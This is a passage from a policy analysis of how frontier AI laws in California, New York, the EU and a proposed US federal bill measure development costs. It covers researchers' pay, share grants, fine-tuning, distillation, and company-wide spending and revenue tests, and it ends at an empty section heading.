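Pay is a poor measure of skill. Suppose two teams of 100 researchers do identical work, each using $50 million of compute. The San Francisco team costs $600,000 a person, for a total of $110 million including compute. The Toronto team costs $200,000 a person, for a total of $70 million. A law that counted salaries toward a $100 million threshold would cover only the San Francisco company, although the models are the same. Pricing compute at market rates avoids this problem because the price of a chip-hour, unlike researchers' pay,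 is roughly the same across countries.

Staff also work on several models at once, so their pay, like the cost of shared experiments, has to be divided among those models. Dividing pay may be harder, because a computing cluster records which job used which chips, but few researchers record how much time they spend on each model.

Counting pay could also discourage hiring, but only near the threshold. A company with costs of $98 million would cross it by hiring seven people at $330,000 each, while one at $30 million or $500 million would have no reason to change its plans. A law that counts compute but exempts pay also distorts the choice, since it encourages developers to hire people instead of renting chips, though that may be harmless or even welcome.

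### Shares that multiply in value

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Sacra. At its listing in November 2026, the company was worth $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. The price of each share rose less because the company issued new shares in between. If the price rose 15-fold, shares worth $400,000 that an engineer received for work in March 2025 were worth $6 million at the listing.

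Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, puts Anthropic employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, who hold about $19.9 billion each, the other employees average about $18 million. At least 400 early employees have shares worth $100 million or more. Under a law that valued shares at their current price, employing any one of those 400 could put a model over the cost threshold.

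Accountants avoid this result by valuing shares on the day the company grants them. Under both American and international standards, companies generally spread the fair value at that date over the years the employee must work to earn the shares. Later changes in price don't affect the expense, which is why Anthropic's share-based pay for the quarter was only about $210,000 per employee. The same approach would suit an AI law, because the value at grant is roughly what the company offered for the work, while the later gain depends mostly on investors.

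The value at grant still has weaknesses. Before a company is listed, someone has to estimate what its shares are worth, and Cottier and colleagues warn that their figures may be especially unreliable for young companies such as early OpenAI. Many private companies grant shares that employees receive only if the company is sold or listed. American rules generally delay the expense until that happens, and the company may then record several years' expense in a single quarter. A regulator should therefore ask for the value of each year's grants rather than the expense in the accounts.

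Some items related to shares have little to do with pay for research. According to its filing, Anthropic will issue employees Class E shares, which carry limited voting rights but no economic rights, so they should not count as a cost. The $2 billion for matching donations benefits employees who give, but it didn't pay for research. A much larger charge, $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the company's $80 billion loss to its rising share price. A law that used total reported expenses would have treated that rise as spending.

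### Unpaid founders and safety researchers

A founder who does research without a salary adds nothing to a count of wages. Founders usually acquire their shares when the company is worth almost nothing, so counting those shares at their value when granted also adds almost nothing. A startup with five unpaid founders could therefore report costs $1.65 million a year lower than an otherwise identical company that pays five employees $330,000 each.

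In the United States, owners of some small companies can save payroll tax by taking profits instead of a salary, and the Internal Revenue Service expects them to pay themselves "reasonable compensation" for their work. An AI law could likewise assign founders a market wage. But these wages are so small relative to a $100 million threshold that ignoring them would do little harm.

Safety researchers are a harder case, because a developer near the threshold could save money by not hiring them. Casper and colleagues' exemption for work that only reduces risks to society would cover some of their pay. But one salary often covers both exempt and ordinary work. A researcher might spend Monday testing whether a model helps with weapons and Tuesday improving the product by training the model to follow instructions. The developer would need to divide the salary by time, and would have an incentive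 to classify Tuesday's work as safety.

### What tax and accounting rules offer

The American research tax credit, in section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, has required companies to separate research wages from other pay since 1981. Financial reporting requires a similar separation because companies must disclose their research and development spending. The two systems treat several of the disputed cases differently.

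| | US research tax credit | US financial reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Whose pay counts | People who do research, or directly supervise or support it | Research and development staff |
| Mixed jobs | By share of time; all pay counts at 80% or more | By a reasonable allocation |
| Shares | Usually their taxable value when the employee receives them | Value at grant, spread over the period of work |
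| Outside researchers | Usually 65% of the fee | The full fee |
| Rented computing | Counts | Counts |
| Owned chips | Don't count | Wear and loss of value count |

The tax credit's most useful feature is the 80% rule, which means a company doesn't have to track the occasional afternoon a full-time researcher spends on other work. The credit's tests also apply separately to each product, process or piece of software, so a company that claims the credit already has to connect its research to particular products. Courts can be strict about the evidence. In *Little Sandy Coal v. Commissioner* (2023), a federal appeals court rejected a claim for work on new ships because the company had not adequately documented how much of its employees' activity was experimentation.

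Companies want to report high research spending when they claim the tax credit, and would want to report low spending under an AI law. A regulator with access to both figures could ask why a developer had claimed $60 million of research wages for a model on its tax return but reported only $20 million to the AI regulator. The figures might legitimately differ, since the credit excludes research done abroad, but the company would have to explain the difference. Tax returns are confidential, so the legislature would have to authorise the comparison.

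Company accounts are easier to get and auditors have checked them, but they don't show the cost of one model. They also depend on the accounting standard. American companies generally record research and development as an expense immediately. International standards require companies to treat some development spending as an asset once a project looks feasible, and to record that spending as an expense gradually over later years. Two companies with the same payroll could therefore report quite different expenses for the year they trained a model.

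Starting with annual reports for 2027, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, requires listed companies to disclose how much employee pay is included in each main category of expense. Outsiders will then be able to see how much of a listed AI developer's expenses is pay, but the figures won't be broken down by model.

Both systems use actual pay, so neither solves the problem of the San Francisco and Toronto teams. A regulator could instead set a standard annual rate for research staff, much as a cloud price sets a standard rate for chips. At Cottier and colleagues' figure of $330,000, each team of 100 would cost $33 million, regardless of location or share price. The rate would be the same for a famous researcher and a new graduate. The developer would still decide how many people to count as having worked on the model, which is probably the easiest number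 to understate.

### When agents replace engineers

Replacing engineers with AI agents can shift a developer's spending from salaries to compute. Suppose a developer employs 200 engineers at $500,000 each and replaces half of them with agents that use $20 million of compute a year. The developer saves $30 million a year. Under a law that counts all development compute but no salaries, its measured cost rises by $20 million. Under a law that counts only the final training run, its measured cost doesn't change. The measured cost falls by $30 million only if the law counts both salaries and the agents' compute.

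Laboratories increasingly use AI to develop AI. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's amended filing, in which the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan.

Agents can cost very little. Sacra reports that about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in a 21-hour search of biological datasets. At the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for text generated by its Fable 5.1 model, the search would have cost at most $10,500. A researcher on $330,000 a year earns that in about 66 working hours. Developing a model takes far more than one search, but if agents stay this cheap, replacing staff with them could remove most of the pay from a developer's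 costs while adding little to its spending on compute.

The price also depends on who owns the agents. Anthropic can run Claude for the cost of the chips, while a startup that rents the same agents pays a list price that includes Anthropic's profit. If a law counted what each company paid, the startup would report a higher cost for the same work. Valuing the agents' chip-hours at the cloud price would treat both companies alike, but only Anthropic knows how many chip-hours its agents use.

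## Base models, fine-tuning and distillation

A developer can save on chips, data and salaries by starting from a model that someone else has trained. Suppose a five-person firm downloads an open-weight model that cost $120 million to train, then spends $50,000 adapting it to review contracts. If the base model's cost counts, the firm exceeds a $100 million threshold despite spending only $50,000 itself. If it doesn't count, a richer company can spend $28 million improving the same base model and report only that amount, even though the resulting model cost $148 million in total.

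Companies build on each other's models. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, notes that Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with several smaller models, which it had made by fine-tuning Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. Meta had trained the largest of these base models, which has 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, which required roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens, each pass through them required about 1.7 × 10^21 operations, less than a three-thousandth as many, and cost about $2,400 at $2 a chip-hour. Counting only this fine-tuning would leave out nearly everything that made the model capable, including Meta's pretraining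 and the development of R1.

### SB 1047's test for fine-tuning

SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning instead of adding its cost to that of the base model. This threshold applied only if the base was already a covered model. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the final text in an archive of AI laws, the bill covered the new model if fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million at cloud prices. The company that did the fine-tuning would then have had a developer's full duties. The five-person firm would have had none of these duties, however much its base model cost to train.

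The $10 million condition that Wiener added in August 2024 would have made little difference to this test. The June version, as the California State Assembly described it, used the operations figure alone. On H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, which cost $42 million at $2 an hour. A model could have met the operations threshold but not the dollar threshold only if chips cost less than 47 cents an hour, or 95 cents in 8-bit arithmetic.

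The cost test made more difference to the original developer, whose duties extended to modified copies, called derivatives. A fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that range is about 7 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 operations. Within it, the original developer had to take reasonable care over somebody else's fine-tuning. Above it, the fine-tuner took over that duty. Below it, on a literal reading, the copy was neither a derivative nor a new covered model, even if the fine-tuning had removed its safeguards, though the original developer still had to explain in its safety protocol how it tested for the risks of such changes.

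A larger gap arose when the base model fell below the threshold. If one company trained a base with 9 × 10^25 operations and another added 5 × 10^25, the fine-tuning test did not apply, because the base was not a covered model. A regulator could have argued that the finished model met the main test because it took 1.4 × 10^26 operations in total. But if the base's operations counted, every fine-tuned copy of a covered model would have passed 10^26, and the separate fine-tuning test would have had no purpose.

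### New York's test for distillation

Under the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, a distilled model was a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million and its teacher, the model whose outputs it learned from, met the main test of 10^26 operations and $100 million. The act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A model as large as its teacher therefore fell outside the definition, and arguably so did one that copied only its teacher's programming skill. Applying the definition would also have required comparing the two models' capabilities, the kind of judgment a threshold is supposed to avoid.

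The test would have missed most companies that depend on other firms' models, because the Act imposed duties only on developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. A startup that spent $20 million distilling a rival's best model would have had a frontier model and no obligations. The test would also have missed DeepSeek-V3, whose final run cost slightly more than $5 million, because its teacher had used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

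In practice, the test would mainly have stopped large developers from leaving their smaller models out of their safety protocols. Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled the small and mid-sized versions of Llama 4 from a larger model called Behemoth, which is the kind of case the test would have suited if Behemoth was large enough. The 2026 amendments repealed the test without replacing it.

### The "preceding foundation model"

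SB 53 has no separate test for fine-tuning or distillation. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's count of operations includes the original training run, later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and any other material "modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses a nearly identical sentence.

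This plainly covers a company that keeps improving its own model, but it is much less clear what happens when someone else did the original run. Suppose company A trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company, B, trains it further with 2 × 10^25. At $2 an hour, computing cost A $126 million and B $28 million. A has no duties under SB 53 because its model is below 10^26 operations.

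On the broad reading, B's model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. The sentence refers to "the original training run" without requiring that B performed it, and "a preceding foundation model" would be an odd way to describe only B's own earlier work.

The narrow reading relies instead on the definition of "frontier developer", the term SB 53 uses for those who have duties under it. A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to meet the threshold. B has used only 2 × 10^25 operations, so it is not a frontier developer. If both definitions mean what they appear to, B's product is a frontier model with no frontier developer, and nobody has to publish anything about it.

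The narrow reading, on which B did not "use" A's operations, fits the text better. B's critics could reply that the threshold in the second definition refers back to the first, which counts the original run, so B "used" A's operations by building on them. But this strains the ordinary meaning of "used". The narrow reading also fits the legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and said that further legislation may be needed then.

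Commentators tend toward the opposite reading. Curl thinks the statute "seems to say" that the base model's compute counts, but doesn't discuss the words "the person has used". In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck describes both laws as counting cumulative compute, including fine-tuning. That description could apply to a company fine-tuning its own model or to one fine-tuning another company's.

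Curl also describes a practical problem with the broad reading. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used for Qwen, so a company that fine-tunes a Qwen model may not know whether the total exceeds 10^26, and the state may not know either. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might become a frontier developer although it does nothing to advance AI. This was unlikely with the models available when SB 53 passed. The largest open model in the Qwen3 series at its release in April 2025 used 22 billion of its weights for each token and trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^24 operations, or about 5% of the threshold. Crossing the threshold this way will become more likely as open models grow.

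But Curl sees a danger in the narrow reading too, because companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, could fine-tune open models and offer near-frontier abilities with little oversight. As a compromise, Curl would count cumulative compute but apply the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business, such as Google but not Airbnb. That would protect the five-person contract firm only if adapting one model isn't a "substantial" business, which might be hard to argue if the firm sells nothing else.

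Curl suggests that California's Department of Technology could adopt the compromise, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. It collected public comments until June 2026 and must report on the definitions by 1 January 2027. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the criteria it must consider, including whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them, how simple the definitions are and whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. The narrow reading does better on the first two, because B knows its own compute and may never learn A's. Neither reading is easy for an outsider to verify. New York may settle the matter sooner because, as Gluck notes, its regulators can make rules directly.

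The same gap affects modified versions of models already above the threshold. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a frontier developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the bill, asks whether the original developer must update its report when a third party, perhaps anonymous, modifies an open model. The better answer is no, because the duty belongs to the developer that deploys the modified version. But on the narrow reading the third party isn't a frontier developer, so no one has to report the change.

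B would have a weaker argument under the federal bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), proposed by Representative Jay Obernolte, repeats the phrase about a preceding foundation model but drops the words "the person has used". It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. B could still argue that its own training used too little computing power, but the broad reading is more natural under this wording. The bill's main duties also depend on a company's revenue and spending, so B might have few obligations even as a frontier developer.

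The bill also creates a problem by replacing "material modifications" with "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed. Its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding a feature, and the last two may take no training. The definition also applies only to frontier models, so on a literal reading someone has to know that a model is a frontier model before deciding which operations to count. An official would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications, which could fix some of these problems.

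### Europe's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act places duties on a model's "provider". Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) gives the usual sign of such a change as a modification that used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that many European businesses only adapt existing models and should not be "unduly burdened" for small changes.

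Company B used 22% of A's compute, so it would not become a provider under the European test. It would have needed more than 3 × 10^25 operations, which happens to match SB 1047's figure for fine-tuning. The European threshold rises with the compute used to train the base model, while SB 1047's would have stayed the same. For a base model trained with 10^27 operations, the European test requires 3.3 × 10^26 operations of further training.

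The result can change if A keeps its compute secret. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that when the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. B's 2 × 10^25 is six times the higher threshold, so B would become a provider because A didn't disclose its compute. B could often avoid this by estimating A's compute from the number of weights and training tokens, if A published those.

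A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* describes an earlier draft, under which the company would have had to document its own changes and summarise only the data it had added. This is probably the best feature of the European approach, because the contract firm would not have to explain how a large company trained the base model.

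The weakness of a relative test is that it is most lenient for the strongest models. A company that adds 4 × 10^24 operations to a base model trained with 10^25 becomes a provider, since it has added 40% of the original, but it would not become one by adding the same amount to a base of 9 × 10^25. The Commission can answer that the stronger base model already has a provider with its own duties, but that provider may know nothing about the later training.

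A third is also a lot of compute by the standards of recent reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 used less than 10% as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4o, its probable base. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, though some of the gain came from running the model for longer on each question. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining and raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Neither improvement would have met the one-third test if an outside company had made it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another of the firm's summaries, describes the test as only "indicative", so the Commission could still find a significant change.

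The draft guidelines would have covered some smaller modifications. A modifier could have taken on the duties for systemic risk if it knew, or should have known, that the base model and the modification together exceeded 10^25 operations. A company that added 2.5 × 10^24 operations to a base model of 8 × 10^24 would have met this test, although it added less than a third of the base model's compute.

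### Exempting what is free and open

Casper and colleagues would exclude the base model's cost if the model was openly available and the developer got it free from someone else. Their second principle is to count the costs a developer incurs through its own "activities, purchases, and partnerships". They exempt open resources because information about the cost of open models is often impossible to find, and because anyone can already use such a model, so its abilities are a baseline that the new developer did not create.

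The second reason is weaker than the first, because a base model may be harmless when released and become dangerous after a modest amount of further training. People who have the base model therefore don't necessarily have the dangerous version. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that small additions can substantially change a capable model. They mention SB 1047's separate threshold as one possible response, without endorsing it.

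| Rule | Operations that count for company B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 2 × 10^25 | Not covered, because A's model was below the threshold |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, broad reading | 1.1 × 10^26 | B is a frontier developer |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, narrow reading | 2 × 10^25 | B has no duties |
| FRONTIER Act, more natural reading | 1.1 × 10^26 | B is a frontier developer, with duties that depend on its finances |
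| EU guidelines | 2 × 10^25, or 22% of A's total | B is not a provider if it knows or can estimate A's total |
| Casper and colleagues | 2 × 10^25 | A's compute is exempt |

To stop developers from exempting their own work, Casper and colleagues suggest counting the cost of anything the same developer openly released in, for example, the six months before it began the new model. Suppose a company spends $90 million on a base model, publishes the weights and spends another $90 million improving it. The new model would count as $180 million if the second stage began five months after the release, but as $90 million, below a $100 million threshold, if the company waited seven months.

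Few companies would give their rivals a $90 million model and then wait half a year just to avoid paperwork. But a company that publishes its models anyway would get the exemption without giving anything up. It could also dispute when development began, since Casper and colleagues count data collection as part of development, and developers collect data all the time.

A simpler rule would count a developer's own releases however old they are, since the developer knows what it spent on them. The European guidelines already work this way. Orrick explains that they treat a provider's later training as part of the same model's life cycle and apply the one-third test only to other companies.

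### Splitting a project between companies

If A and B are sister companies, the 9 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations look like one project split to stay below 10^26. On the narrow reading of SB 53, the split might work, because the law adds affiliates' revenue to a company's total but not their compute.

New York's law is harder to avoid because its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". A and B could be one person under that definition, and together they used more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 had the same phrase, and it also required courts to disregard corporate structures that affiliated companies had set up to avoid liability. That provision might have been little help here, because it made affiliates share liability for a violation, and there would be no violation if neither company had any duties.

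Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, which prevents them from passing an open model back and forth to reset the count. They acknowledge that this works only if the companies have a contract. Two firms with the same investor could reach an understanding without one. New York's wording would be more useful there, though a regulator would still need evidence of a common plan. Freshfields says that in Europe the coordinator of a consortium is typically the provider, so dividing the work does not leave the model without a provider.

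### Buying access to a model

Many strong models are neither free nor open. Suppose a developer pays $15 million to license a closed base model that cost $90 million to train, and spends $40 million training it further. Casper and colleagues would count the licence fee, for a total of $55 million. Counting the base model's full training cost instead would bring the total to $130 million.

The fee is easy to audit but is a poor guide to the model, because it depends partly on how many customers the owner expects. An owner that expects 20 can charge each of them a small part of what the model cost. Casper and colleagues don't explain whether the buyer should count all, some or none of the base model's operations, although they would allow reasonable estimates when a supplier keeps its figures secret. Their baseline argument for an exemption doesn't apply, because a licensed model isn't open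 to everyone.

Under the original RAISE Act, a buyer that acquired full intellectual property rights to a frontier model became the large developer and took over the seller's duties. A licence would not have had this effect, because the licensor keeps some of the rights.

Sometimes the customer sends training data to the model's owner, which fine-tunes the model on its own chips and rents out the result without handing over the weights. SB 53 counts changes that "the developer applies", and each company could claim that the other applied them. Treating the owner as the developer makes more sense, because it holds the weights and knows every number in the calculation.

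### Distillation from a rival's service

A startup can also train its own model on answers bought from a closed model. Ten billion tokens at $50 per million cost $500,000. If the startup spends another $8 million on training, its total under Casper and colleagues' principles is $8.5 million, even if the closed model cost $300 million. A company that had trained the closed model itself would have to report $308 million for an identical model, because the principles include the cost of a teacher model that a developer builds as part of the project.

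Counting the teacher's full cost toward every student would produce absurdly high figures. A model small enough to run on a phone would count as costing over $300 million if its developer had used answers from a large one. But some students keep most of their teacher's ability. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which retained 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

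When a developer trains a new model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher), SB 53 probably doesn't count the teacher's compute, because the training doesn't modify the teacher. Curl argues that California may need to count it, since a developer could otherwise train a large teacher and release only a smaller student. But a company that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer whether or not it releases the teacher, and if its revenue is high enough, it must also assess the risks of using the teacher internally. It avoids only a transparency report on the student. A startup that buys a teacher's answers instead of training one avoids all of these requirements.

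The European rule on synthetic data counts the compute used to generate the teacher model's answers, but this adds very little to the total. If the teacher uses 200 billion weights for each token, generating ten billion tokens takes 4 × 10^21 operations, or 1/2,500 of the EU threshold.

Any of these rules would be hard to enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, so a startup that disclosed its teacher model could be admitting to a breach of contract. An auditor might find the $500,000 invoice, but it would look the same as an ordinary customer's invoice for the same number of tokens.

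## Counting a whole company's spending or revenue instead

Many disputes over experiments, salaries and base models arise because a law about single models needs a separate cost for each one. Measuring the whole company's spending or revenue avoids this. In an earlier example, a company spent $90 million on experiments and $60 million on three final runs. Its total spending was $150 million regardless of how the law divided the cost of the experiments, while the cost of its largest model ranged from $60 million to $120 million depending on that division.

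In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach. Their sample clause would cover any company that spent over $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and suggest that a legislature could count spending on compute alone.

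### Why regulate companies rather than models

Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do, as the gains from o1's reasoning training showed. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, and they think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

They also list questions that anyone measuring a single model's training has to answer. If a model keeps learning after release, does all the computing used to serve its users count as training? If a developer trains a small model using a better design that a large model discovered, does the large model's compute count toward the small one? Each question has several reasonable answers, so two states with similar laws could disagree about the same model.

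Some dangers come from a company's conduct rather than from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law largely regulates as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A finished drug rarely changes in that way, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A law that regulates companies could also require reports at regular intervals, and nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

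The argument about banks is about what a law should require, not whom it should cover. A legislature could use a model's size to select companies and then regulate everything risky that those companies do. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step, and California and New York have done something close to it.

One objection is that a company could spread its spending among several subsidiaries so that none reaches the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already disregard such arrangements, for instance when labour law treats connected firms as one employer, and that a sham would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier, whose budgets are small. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier companies would still need oversight, but they admit they have no very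 good answer for smaller developers. A $100 million threshold for a single model would also miss these developers.

### Revenue tests in the states

As amended on 8 July 2025, California's SB 53 had no financial test and covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Two bill analyses from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53* (2025), explain how legislators added a revenue test and then increased it.

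The committee's July analysis describes an amendment that limited the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million. The amendment was meant to spare smaller startups, and the figure matched one Anthropic had just proposed for transparency rules. The committee presented the amendment as a response to the experts Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The experts had called compute an imperfect measure that might work best as a first filter, and had warned that monetary cost is hard to calibrate across developers.

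Revenue largely avoids the calibration problem, because companies already report it, auditors check it and nobody has to price a chip-hour. It does less to address the experts' broader doubts about compute, because a second condition can only remove developers from a law, not cover a dangerous one that the first condition missed.

By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's September analysis lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gives no calculation for the number. The same amendments made the bill broader in one respect by adding a lower tier of duties. Under the July amendment, a developer with a 10^26-operation model and $80 million in revenue would have had no duties. It now has to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. A developer with $300 million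 in revenue, however, no longer has to publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same $500 million test. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also singles out "large frontier developers" and will require them to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

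The California and New York tests count all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, whether or not it relates to AI. A bank that earns $20 billion a year and trains one large model is therefore in the upper tier, while a laboratory that has raised $10 billion from investors and sold nothing is in the lower one. The tests also use the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that earns $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 stays in the lower tier until January 2028. Revenue is a fair guide to who can afford to comply, which was the committee's main concern, but a poor guide to who is building the most powerful models.

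### How the FRONTIER Act measures a company

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill, adds a spending test. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says that tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" lets smaller companies avoid unnecessary red tape. The bill has three tiers, and each higher tier includes the duties of the ones below.

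| Tier | Condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each such model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development expenditures in 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework, with a yearly independent audit |
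| Very large frontier developer | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such expenditures in 36 months | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

Both dollar figures are totals for the preceding 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month. The $1 billion therefore averages $333 million a year, a third of the rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, and the $50 million in revenue averages only $17 million a year. At its pace in the first half of 2025, when it spent $255 million on research compute and staff, Z.ai would reach $1 billion in about two years. MiniMax, which spent $190 million on the same items in nine months, would reach about $760 million in 36 months and stay below the threshold. (Both figures include some staff who do no research, and neither company would have any duties without a model above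 10^26 operations.)

The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred", whether they are "expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized". Suppose a developer pays $1.2 billion for chips that it uses only for training. If it spreads the cost evenly over six years, its accounts show $600 million in the first 36 months, but under the bill the whole $1.2 billion seems to count when the developer pays. This removes an easy way to stay below the threshold. The purchase would also drop out of the total after 36 months, even if the chips were still running, while a competitor renting the same capacity would keep adding to its total every month.

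A developer must add its affiliates' spending and revenue to its own, which should prevent the simplest ways of splitting them among companies. But the bill's definition of an affiliate refers to companies that control one another "through an intermediary", while the usual wording in American securities rules also covers direct control. Read literally, the bill leaves out a subsidiary that a developer owns directly. A court would probably reject that reading, and Congress could rule it out by adding the word "directly".

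The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees that day, according to *US HB9925* (2026), a page on the bill tracker LegiScan. LegiScan listed no further action as of early September. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets, so a federal spending test could displace the states' revenue tests.

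### Which expenses the bill would reach

An expense counts if it is "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". This wording is broad enough to settle most of the disputes that arise from measuring the cost of each model separately.

| Expense | Does it count? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs, failed runs and experiments | Yes | Very little |
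| Chips the company owns | Yes, for the share used in development | How to divide chips that also serve users |
| Free cloud credits | Probably not | Whether shares given in return are an amount "paid" |
| Data licences | Yes, for the part that covers training | How to divide a flat fee |
| Human feedback | Yes, from employees or contractors | Very little |
| Copyright settlements | Arguably | Whether the payment is for development or for past infringement |
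| Researchers' pay | Yes | How to value shares and divide mixed jobs |
| An open model from another firm | No | Nothing, because the developer paid nothing |
| A licensed model, or answers bought for distillation | Yes | Very little |
| Answering users' requests | No | Where development ends |

The bill counts the whole company's spending, so failed runs and experiments don't have to be assigned to a particular model. An annotator's wage counts whether it is a labour cost or a data cost. Free resources still aren't counted. The startup that used $110 million of computing, mostly on free credits, has probably "paid or incurred" only the $30 million it spent in cash.

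Share-based pay and legal settlements can be large enough to change a company's tier, even at these thresholds. Anthropic's share-based pay probably came to about $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If "incurred" includes the accounting value of shares, and most of them went to technical staff, a few months of such pay could put a company in the large tier. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement would do so alone if it is attributable to training, though the company could reply that the payment was for keeping pirated books, not for training on them. Neither question changes Anthropic's tier, because it spends far more than $1 billion anyway, but a smaller developer could face both.

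Acquisitions are harder to count. If a developer buys a startup that spent $400 million on AI over the past two years, the startup becomes an affiliate, and its $400 million probably counts toward the developer's total. If the developer paid $2 billion for the startup, and much of that money bought an existing model, that part of the price also looks attributable to development. But adding it to the $400 million would count the same work twice.

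A company-wide measure avoids the question of which model an expense belongs to, so the most important boundary is between building AI and running it. If a company spends $2 billion on chips over 36 months, $900 million counts if 45% of the chips' time goes to development, and $1.1 billion counts if 55% does. An auditor can check the split because computing clusters keep records of which job used which chips. The categories are less clear, because a developer may train on its users' conversations, and a model that learns continuously is running and training at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan's question about continual learning therefore remains.

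The bill's definition of "artificial intelligence" is broad too. It comes from a 2020 statute and includes almost any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A carmaker's self-driving research and a shop's recommendation software would count, although neither has much to do with the risks the bill addresses. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause is narrower and counts only work on models intended to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks.

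### Counting security and safety tests

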